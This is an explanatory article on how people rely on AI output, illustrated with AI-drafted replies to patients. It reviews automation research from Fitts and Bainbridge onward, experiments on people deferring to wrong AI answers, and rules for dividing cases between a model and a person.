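# Where AI output should end and human judgment begin in AI interfaces, and how users can learn it

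## What it means to rely on AI output, and where human judgment comes in

When artificial intelligence (AI) gives people an answer, summary, draft or recommendation at work, they have to decide whether to act on it, check it first, or settle the matter themselves. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined versions of this decision since the early 1950s, when the machines were meant for air traffic control. With generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, people now face the same decision in offices, classrooms and clinics.

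### A drafted reply to a patient

Many patients can write to their doctor through a portal, a secure website tied to their medical record. The number of these messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to a study covered in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Many primary care doctors have turned to generative AI for help. The software drafts a reply from the patient's message and parts of the record, and the doctor can edit the draft, discard it or send it as is.

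*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study, reproduces an AI-drafted reply to a patient whose knee was better but whose elbow hurt. The 103-word draft gave the date of the next appointment, noted that no test results were available yet, and raised the possibility of an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy. The doctor's own reply was 59 words long.

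Suppose a later draft to the same patient makes three statements: Monday's blood test came back normal; the elbow pain most likely comes from overuse; and the patient should take ibuprofen for a week and book an x-ray if the pain persists. The test result is a fact from the record, which the doctor can confirm in seconds. The overuse is an inference that nothing in the record settles, so the doctor may have to question the patient or examine the arm. Taking ibuprofen is a recommended action that depends on the inference and on facts missing from the draft, such as whether the patient takes a blood thinner.

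A doctor signs the AI-drafted reply, but the signature does not show which parts needed a doctor's judgment. In a study summarised by Cheng (2026), *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, Poursoltan and colleagues looked at where doctors' editing time went. Edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but edits to scheduling were so frequent that they took the most time in total, even though scheduling generally doesn't require medical training.

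A hospital could settle exactly who decides what and still have to work out what the screen should show. On this screen, the blood test, the overuse and the ibuprofen all appear in the same typeface and the same assured tone, so a doctor reading quickly cannot see that one sentence came from a laboratory system and the next is a guess.

A clear screen is of little use to a doctor who cannot recognise a bad inference, so doctors must also learn to recognise one. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 test in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from one hospital system 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Although every doctor had full authority to change the drafts, all but one "sent" at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reported.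 According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of them failed to deal adequately with the errors. This was a small simulation with fictitious patients, and doctors may take more care with real ones.

### Reliance, trust and the two ways to go wrong

Reliance means acting on an AI output. In the 2025 talk *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao stresses that reliance is an observable action. A doctor who sends an AI-drafted message has relied on it, whatever they think of it. Trust, by contrast, is defined by Lee and See in *Trust in automation* (2004) as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it, and people may also rely on output they do not much trust. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, while a doctor with forty unanswered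 messages may send AI drafts despite doubts about them.

People can rely on a system too much or too little, errors that Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997. These are now usually called overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

| | The doctor accepts the output | The doctor rejects the output |
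|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance: the correct test result goes to the patient | Underreliance: the doctor deletes a correct test result |
| **The output is wrong** | Overreliance: a patient on a blood thinner receives the advice to take ibuprofen | Appropriate reliance: the doctor strikes out the ibuprofen |

Some definitions of overreliance are broader than the one in the table. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also includes handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate, even before anyone knows whether the output is wrong. The table's narrower definition has the advantage that an observer who knows the right answer can use it to score overreliance.

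But a good total score can be misleading. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a person who accepts everything will be right just as often without catching any of the errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, calls this mere compliance. Appropriate reliance requires both discrimination, which is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the willingness to act on the difference. Formal measures are meant to separate discrimination from a general readiness to accept outputs.

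The table also classifies reliance by outcome, which can be harsh. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) discusses an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who accepts the system's answer has made a sensible choice, even on the rare occasion when the answer is wrong. Accepting that wrong answer counts as appropriate reliance when judged by strategy, but as overreliance when judged by outcome. Both ways of judging are useful, and "overreliance" in the outcome sense doesn't imply that the person was careless.

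Liao treats the strategic version as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let *m* be the person's estimate of the chance that the model is right, *h* their estimate of the chance that they would be right alone, *R* the reward for a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Relying on the model is worth *mR* − (1 − *m*)*L*, and deciding alone is worth *hR* − (1 − *h*)*L*. The difference is (*m* − *h*)(*R* + *L*), so if the payoffs are the same either way, the person should rely on the model whenever *m* is greater than *h*. Misjudging either number can lead to the wrong choice. A doctor who thinks too highly of the drafts will overrely on them, and so will one who underestimates their own ability to assess an elbow.

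This comparison omits a third option, verification, which means checking an output against something other than the system that produced it. A reader can verify the first sentence of the elbow draft by comparing it with the laboratory results. Asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" is not verification, and Passi and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models, the systems behind such chatbots, often responded to a challenge by apologising and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

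Checking everything in an AI draft would use up the time the draft was supposed to save, so people look for signs of which outputs need checking. Stated confidence is one such sign if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answer is right. About 80% of the inferences that a well-calibrated system labels 80% likely turn out to be true.

Dependency develops over time, as continued use leaves a person less able to do the task, or to judge the output, without the system's help. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from overreliance, which is a failure in a single instance, and argues that either can occur without the other. A doctor might send only correct drafts for five years, never overrelying, and still end up unable to assess an elbow complaint alone. Ibrahim and colleagues concede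 that few people regret losing the mental arithmetic that calculators replaced, since calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry about language models because the skills at stake are broad, such as critical reasoning, and the models are not yet reliable enough across those areas to replace them.

### Dividing the work, from 1951 to 2004

The earliest systematic answer to which tasks should go to people and which to machines was a list of 11 statements about their relative strengths. It appeared in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, and *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling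 the relevant parts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people.

Several of the human strengths on the list, such as recall of stored facts, would be hard to defend today. Fitts and his co-authors anticipated this, writing that they could not "foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". A deeper objection, which would apply even to an updated list, is that it compares person and machine one function at a time, as though handing over a function left the rest of the job unchanged. Critics such as Dekker and Woods call this assumption the "substitution myth" and argue that automation creates new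 human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou reasonably defend the list as a theory of which functions people automate. But they largely concede the critics' point by saying that, as a theory, it does not aim to guide engineering decisions.

Later frameworks described degrees of automation instead of a choice between person and machine. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. Above that, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at the top it acts without human input. A drafted reply that is sent only when the doctor presses "send" falls in the middle.

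A single number for a whole system doesn't show how automation differs between parts of the work, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the elbow case, the software finds the test result, infers overuse and selects ibuprofen, and the doctor presses send. A hospital that says the doctor is in control because of that last step is describing only one of the four stages.

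*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to operators in industrial plants who watch automatic controls and take over when they fail. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate all they can and leave them the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. But they have spent the preceding months watching, and both manual skill and working knowledge fade without use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

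Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hardest irony is that when a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, a human must still judge whether those decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

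The doctor has one advantage over the plant operator, who has to keep up with a running process. The doctor can stop to open the record or telephone the patient, so checking a draft is impossible only for the parts the doctor has no independent way to verify. But the doctor's skills fade just as the operator's do. Bainbridge's conclusion also applies here, that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

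Lee and See turned the argument into a design goal, which is that people's trust should match what the automation can do. They described harm from both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See also called this match calibration, though they applied the word to a person's trust, while the definition above applies it to stated confidence. They added that trust should have specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions of a machine. For example, a doctor might trust the drafts on test results but doubt them on diagnoses.

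### What generative AI changed

Before language models, most experiments on reliance used systems that gave one answer to one question. The researchers knew the right answer, and the participant either accepted or rejected the advice. Passi and colleagues point out that generative AI doesn't fit this design, because an output can be partly right, and for some outputs no right answer is available. The elbow draft as a whole doesn't fit in any single cell of the table. Its test result may be correct, its inference mistaken and its advice harmless, and the doctor may keep one sentence, rewrite another and take only an idea from the third.

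*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) concludes from such difficulties that researchers should treat reliance on generative AI as a set of distinct behaviours with different effects on learning, rather than as a single quantity to be matched to the system's accuracy. That is persuasive for student essays, but it would go too far for the doctor's reply, where a blood test was either normal or not, and the table still works if the reader applies it claim by claim. The table stops working where people disagree about what a good output is. Liao gives the example of a job applicant's cover letter written by a language model. The applicant wants it to persuade, the employer wants it to be true, and rival applicants want a fair contest.

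Errors have also become harder to see. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a language model's fabricated statements can appear in the same fluent and often confident prose as its true ones, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe. Readers tend to take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, according to Passi and colleagues, and the volume of text makes it harder to check. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports a Dartmouth study that used 146,000 portal conversations to compare AI drafts with doctors' own replies. The drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The length may be a matter of taste, since a draft can differ from a doctor's reply without being worse, but the inaccurate details are errors, and the doctors had to find them in otherwise presentable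 paragraphs.

Finally, one tool now serves many tasks. An autopilot has a narrow job, and a pilot can learn over the years where it fails. The software that drafts the elbow reply can also summarise a chart, translate a leaflet or suggest a diagnosis, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such versatility fosters an "illusion of universal competence". *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, many of them on GPT-4, a model since superseded. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' replies, or better, for clarity and informational adequacy, and several studies found them more empathetic. In live use, however, clinicians adopted few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. A doctor's good experience with the wording of these drafts is therefore a poor guide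 to whether the next one is right about the elbow. The low adoption doesn't prove underreliance, since a doctor is right to discard a draft that contains a mistake.

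## How seeing an AI answer changes a person's judgment

A doctor who reads the message about the elbow without a draft may decide they can't tell what is wrong and phone the patient. If the screen already shows "most likely overuse", the doctor may agree with that instead. In experiments published since 2025, people who could see an AI answer were less likely to say they didn't know and more confident in what they wrote. Some also abandoned their own correct answers.

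The psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith showed in 1996 that people volunteer an answer once their confidence in it passes a threshold, and that they set this threshold higher when mistakes are penalized more heavily. An AI answer could therefore lead people to commit to an answer by raising their confidence, lowering the threshold, or both.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about films across five experiments. The questions were about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so a language model is likely to invent them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did.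 Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty, and the researchers counted both as suspending judgment.

In Study 1a, some participants could send each question to the model while others had no AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b instead showed anyone who asked one of three answers recorded for that question in Study 1a, chosen at random. Someone who asked about Asenath's pet, which is a cat, read that it was a monkey, a falcon or a dove. People without AI suspended judgment on 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI.

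The later experiments also scored accuracy, and some participants had money riding on it.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 (812), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
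| Study 3 (843), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The number of right answers fell by about two thirds in the unpaid groups, so the AI's advice must have displaced answers that people would otherwise have got right, rather than only filling gaps in their knowledge. As a rough check on copying, a participant who copied all eighteen recorded AI answers would score about 11% on average, because two of them match answers that the researchers accepted (a white kit and a green turtle). The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

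Their confidence, by contrast, was higher with AI. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the average among unpaid participants was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People who answered "I don't know" also gave ratings, which would lower the average without AI, but these answers made up only 17% of that group's responses, far too few to explain a 46-point gap.

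In the paid groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people suspend judgment more often and that AI would weaken this effect. Payment had little effect in Study 2. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, payment raised suspension by similar amounts with and without AI. Paid participants with AI also asked for advice on fewer questions than unpaid ones (4.5 of the six, against 5.3) and got more questions right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Based on the rates in the table, paid participants in Study 3 would have lost an average of about 36 cents each with AI and about 3 cents each without it.

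In Study 4, participants no longer chose whether to ask the AI. Its answer appeared beside each question, like the summary at the top of search results, and suspension fell about as far as before. This matters for the patient portal, where the draft is usually waiting before the doctor has formed a view.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the level of confidence at which people decide they know enough. Their results fit that explanation, but confidence rose so much that few people would have fallen below the threshold even if it hadn't changed. The remedy for misplaced confidence is better information about when the AI is right, whereas the remedy for a lowered threshold is to add steps that make people slower to accept an answer.

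### Puzzles that anyone can check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles whose answers a person can check with a little arithmetic, whereas checking an answer about a film mostly meant finding the film. They adapted seven items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people first think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

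Shaw and Nave embedded ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4o, in the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short rationale. In Study 1, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 could use the assistant if they wanted. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, which shows only a limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

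People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident overall than people working alone (77.0% compared with 65.3%), and those who happened to get more puzzles on which the assistant was wrong were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. In pooled data from three experiments with 1,372 people, participants who consulted the assistant when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender.

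That figure is probably too high. The assistant's wrong answer was the intuitive one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants must have thought of 10 cents before seeing the assistant give the same answer. The experiments did not record what people thought before they opened the chat. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is more reliable evidence of harm, because the experiments randomly assigned who had the assistant and which puzzles it got wrong.

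In Study 2, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy whether or not the assistant was right, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that it made people less selective about which advice they followed. Hurried participants who chose to use the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In Study 3, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice it consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group. It also accepted slightly more of the right advice, so its members were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more wary. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, we can't tell how much each contributed. Even this group solved only 45.5%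 of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles its members did without the assistant.

### Confidence passes from the system to the user

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people to rate their confidence after every puzzle and found that it did not differ significantly between puzzles the assistant got right and puzzles it got wrong. This makes higher confidence more harmful than it would be if it rose only when the AI was right. People were more likely to be right when they felt surer, but their ratings were little help in detecting a faulty assistant.

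People's confidence in themselves also seems to move towards the confidence an AI expresses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this in a randomised experiment, reported in *As Confidence Aligns*. The shift could persist after the AI was no longer involved, and it was smaller when participants learned straight away whether their decisions were right.

This complicates Liao's comparison between the model's chance of being right (*m*) and the person's own (*h*), which assumes that people can judge the two separately. If a confidently worded draft raises the doctor's confidence in their own reading of the elbow, the doctor may treat their agreement with the draft as a second opinion, even though the draft partly produced that agreement. A tentatively worded draft could presumably also make a competent person doubt a sound judgment.

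People can be overconfident even when the AI's advice isn't rigged. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people solved logic problems like those in law school admissions tests. Help from a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but the people who had it overestimated their scores by about 4. Koch also describes a study by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

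### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Unlike people answering film trivia or solving puzzles, physicians bring years of training to the advice they read. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

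Three assessors who did not know the physicians' groups scored the reasoning on each case. Physicians who saw unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who saw altered ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with altered ones.

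The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping one group, and the rest from bad advice harming the other. If the physicians who received bad advice would have scored 73% on their own, the errors left them no worse off than having no AI.

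To separate the benefits of AI advice from its harms, researchers need a record of what people thought before they saw it. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed such data from 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. On the five cases where the AI was wrong, its advice lowered the share of correct judgments from 51.0% to 43.9%. When participants started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 85% of the time, but when they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched only about 10% of the time. Underreliance was therefore more common than overreliance. This fits the earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), in which experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices tend to follow poor advice.

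Liu applied the same measures to 244 non-experts who judged works of art. Their accuracy on the misleading cases fell further, from 51.2% to 34.0%. The people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. This pattern would make sense if people differ mainly in how readily they accept advice, and much less in how well they tell right advice from wrong.

Experience does not always protect people this well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when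 it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The dermatology results may differ because Liu's participants committed to a judgment before they saw the advice.

### Whether deferring is a mistake

Most of these participants had good reason to expect sound advice. Someone who has usually found chatbots right may be reasoning well when they trust one that researchers have set up to be wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the system is statistically superior.

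Participants who followed the AI could still have been sensibly delegating to a tool they thought was reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues believe that their design rules this out because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. When the researchers tried the film questions on newer systems (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. People without AI got 27.5% right in the unpaid groups, so by Liao's rule, anyone who thought the AI had a better chance than that should have preferred its answer to their own.

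Answering instead of writing "I don't know" was not foolish either. A right answer gained 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, and paid participants with AI in Study 2 put their confidence at 73.5 on average. Their mistake was overestimating how well the AI would do on this kind of question. The result was overreliance, but much of their behaviour was a reasonable strategy given what they believed.

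Shaw and Nave's figures also support the objection. In Study 1, the assistant was right about half the time, and people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people had followed it at the same rates, it would have raised average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. This advantage disappeared in Study 3 among participants who received money and feedback, because they did much better on their own. They solved 63.3% of the puzzles with the assistant available and 64.2% without it.

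The objection is weaker when answers are easy to check. People can see that $1.10 and 10 cents do not add up to $1.10 without estimating a chatbot's general reliability, and anyone who did the sum could have kept the assistant's right answers and rejected its wrong ones. The effect of payment in the film experiments also suggests that people could have done better. In Liao's comparison, larger rewards and losses make a choice matter more without changing which option is better, so people who deferred only because they thought the AI knew more should not have changed their behaviour for 10 cents. But in Study 4, paying people doubled the share of right answers, from 7% to 14%. Some unpaid participants must therefore have deferred to save effort, which is understandable in a survey with a base payment of 30 pence. A doctor with forty unanswered messages also has reason to save effort, but the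 consequences of a mistake can be much more serious.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that was usually right, so it is unknown whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when using one. If they did, average accuracy would fall little or not at all, but the remaining errors would reach the patient as confident statements.

A rational person who defers should also stop once the advice gets worse. Estimates in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs, suggest that people give an AI's recommendation more weight the more accurate they believe it to be. But it is hard to notice when the accuracy changes. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of thirty problems. Participants chose an advantageous move 69.6% of the time in the ten problems before the change.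 This fell to 20.8% in the next five problems, close to the accuracy of the advice, and rose to 32.8% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so harder problems do not explain the fall. Deferring had helped these players at first, and they were beginning to adapt, but by the end only about 8% of those whose earlier scores were high enough to compare had recovered to at least 90% of their former level.

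*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* points out that physicians often get no feedback on whether their diagnoses were right, so they may have even less information to judge by. If the elbow pain was not from overuse and the patient goes to another clinic, the doctor who sent the draft may still believe it was right.

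## Dividing cases between the system and the person

In most of the experiments described so far, people could see an AI answer to the question they were deciding. A clinic could instead let software answer some patient messages on its own and pass the rest to a doctor without a draft. Nobody would have to judge a draft, but the clinic would need a reliable way to tell which messages the software can handle.

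### Advising, combining and delegating

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic ways for a person and a model to work together. In assistance, the model advises and the person decides. In combination, the person and the model each judge the case, and a fixed rule merges their judgments. Astronomers, for example, have identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications of images with those of a neural network. In delegation, each case goes either to the person or to the model. Online platforms delegate when software removes obviously prohibited posts and leaves ambiguous ones to human moderators. Delegation needs a router, a component that assigns each case to the person or the model. Assigning a case to the person is called deferral.

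The usual goal is complementarity, where the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, split this into two conditions. The joint decisions must be right more often than the person's, and more often than the AI's. When the AI is the stronger party, a person can meet the first condition just by copying its answers. To meet the second, the person must correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose software answers 900 of 1,000 messages to a clinic correctly. If doctors fix 30 of the 100 wrong answers but spoil 40 of the right ones, the clinic ends up with 890 right answers, 10 fewer than with the software alone.

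### The deferral rule

Under delegation, the best policy is to apply Liao's comparison to each case. The router gives a case to the person when the person's chance of being right, *h*(*x*), is higher than the model's, *m*(*x*), where *x* is the features of the case that the router can see. The router, rather than the person, now has to estimate both chances.

This version of the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores the time the person spends. A clinic that thinks a missed fracture is worse than an unnecessary x-ray should compare expected losses instead, and a clinic short of doctors should defer to a doctor only when the doctor's advantage is worth the time. The rule also leaves out reasons other than accuracy for wanting a person to decide.

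Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages, 800 routine and 200 unusual. The AI is better than the doctor at the routine ones but worse at the unusual ones.

| | Right on 800 routine messages | Right on 200 unusual messages | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI alone** | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 |
| **Doctor alone** | 704 (88%) | 160 (80%) | 864 |
| **Perfect division** | 760 (AI) | 160 (doctor) | 920 |

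Perfect division achieves complementarity. It produces 20 more right answers than the AI alone, and the doctor handles only 200 messages.

Suppose the router misroutes a share *e* of each kind of message. Each misrouted routine message lowers the chance of a right answer by 7 percentage points, so the clinic loses 800*e* × 0.07 = 56*e* right answers. Each misrouted unusual message lowers it by 10 points, so the clinic loses another 200*e* × 0.10 = 20*e*. The total is therefore 920 − 76*e*. It falls to 900, the total for the AI alone, when *e* is 20/76, or about 26%, and any higher error rate makes the division worse than the AI alone. At the break-even point, the doctor answers about 358 messages without adding to the number of right answers.

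The router may make one kind of error more often than the other. If it misroutes a share *r* of the routine messages and a share *u* of the unusual ones, the clinic gets 920 − 56*r* − 20*u* messages right. If the router leaves every message with the AI (*r* = 0, *u* = 1), the total is 900, the same as with no router. Sending too many routine messages to the doctor can push the total below 900, so in this example the router should send a message to the doctor only when there is good evidence that it is unusual. If the router catches half of the unusual messages and wrongly sends 5% of the routine ones to the doctor, the clinic still gets about 907 right.

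*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that routes each question to either an AI or human raters. The raters in its benchmark are laypeople with internet access, and the AI does better than they do on most questions. Under the instructions, the router uses the AI by default and sends a question to the raters only if it clearly matches one of a few narrow patterns. Where people do better on most cases, the router should default to people instead.

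Any such division can also become outdated. If a new version of the software gets 85% of the unusual messages right, the AI alone will answer 930 correctly, while a clinic that keeps sending those messages to the doctor will still get only 920 right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level on a task to matching or exceeding it within one or two years, while remaining weak at other tasks. A clinic would therefore have to remeasure both sides whenever the model changes.

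### What the router can't see

A router, which decides whether the system or the person handles each message, has to work out which messages are routine and which are unusual. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it makes the best possible choices only if its information is detailed enough to separate the cases where the person is better from all the others. It doesn't need the right answers, but the more the person's expertise varies from case to case, the more information it needs about that expertise. A router that could predict the person's judgment in enough detail might make the person unnecessary.

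Routing can work well when the system has all the relevant information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, had language models play a maze game with a human partner. The model and the person each controlled one marker, and the team succeeded when either marker reached the target. On every turn the model chose who would move, and it had a full map, so it could work out whose route was shorter. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B nearly always began by moving their own marker when the routes were equal or their own was shorter. When the person's route was shorter, they gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. Command R, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, was not selective in this way.

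A router with the error rates of the three stronger models would get about 916 of the clinic's 1,000 messages right. However, the maze was a very favourable setting, because the better choice could be found by counting steps on a map. The four human players had also co-written the paper.

Patients' messages are harder to route because a doctor often has information that the system lacks. Suppose the software is right about 82% of messages on joint pain. The doctor has recently examined half of the patients who send them, and is right about 95% of those patients' messages but only 65% of the rest. The doctor is right about 80% overall, so a router that has only the text will leave every message with the software and get 82% right. If the router also had a record of which patients the doctor had examined, it could send their messages to the doctor and raise overall accuracy to 88.5%. Nalisnick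 and colleagues show that training cannot remove this loss in accuracy unless the router gets the missing information.

The clinic could instead let the doctor pick which messages to take, but the doctor can't see everything either. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model in which a person decides whether to hand a decision to a machine and does not review what the machine then does. The person sees some features of the situation and the machine sees others. For example, a driver may not know about a hidden driveway that tends to cause accidents, while a self-driving car may not know about a large sports event nearby. Each has to treat situations that look the same to them in the same way. The driver can therefore only compare the car's average performance with their own across all the situations they can't tell apart, and will sometimes hand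 over or keep the wrong ones.

Which cases people hand over affects how designers should build the machine. Greenwood and colleagues imagine a flight-booking agent that people never use for business trips, because the right booking depends on company rules and a particular itinerary. The designer should optimise this agent for personal travel, even if it gets worse at business trips. The machine that is most accurate alone can perform far worse in combination with a person than one built for the cases it will be given. Finding the best design is computationally intractable in general, but Greenwood and colleagues give efficient methods for several broad classes of problem. In their simulations, repeatedly adjusting the machine to the way people used it often worked quite well without finding the best design. The risk of specialising is that a traveller who does use the agent for a business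 trip will get a worse booking than a general-purpose agent would have made.

### Merging two judgments

Knowledge that only the doctor has is less of an obstacle when the clinic combines the doctor's judgment with the model's, because the doctor's answer reflects some of it. Nalisnick and colleagues examine a method from Kerrigan and colleagues that combines the two using Bayes' rule. For each possible answer, the method multiplies the model's probability by how often the person has given their current answer in past cases where that possible answer was correct.

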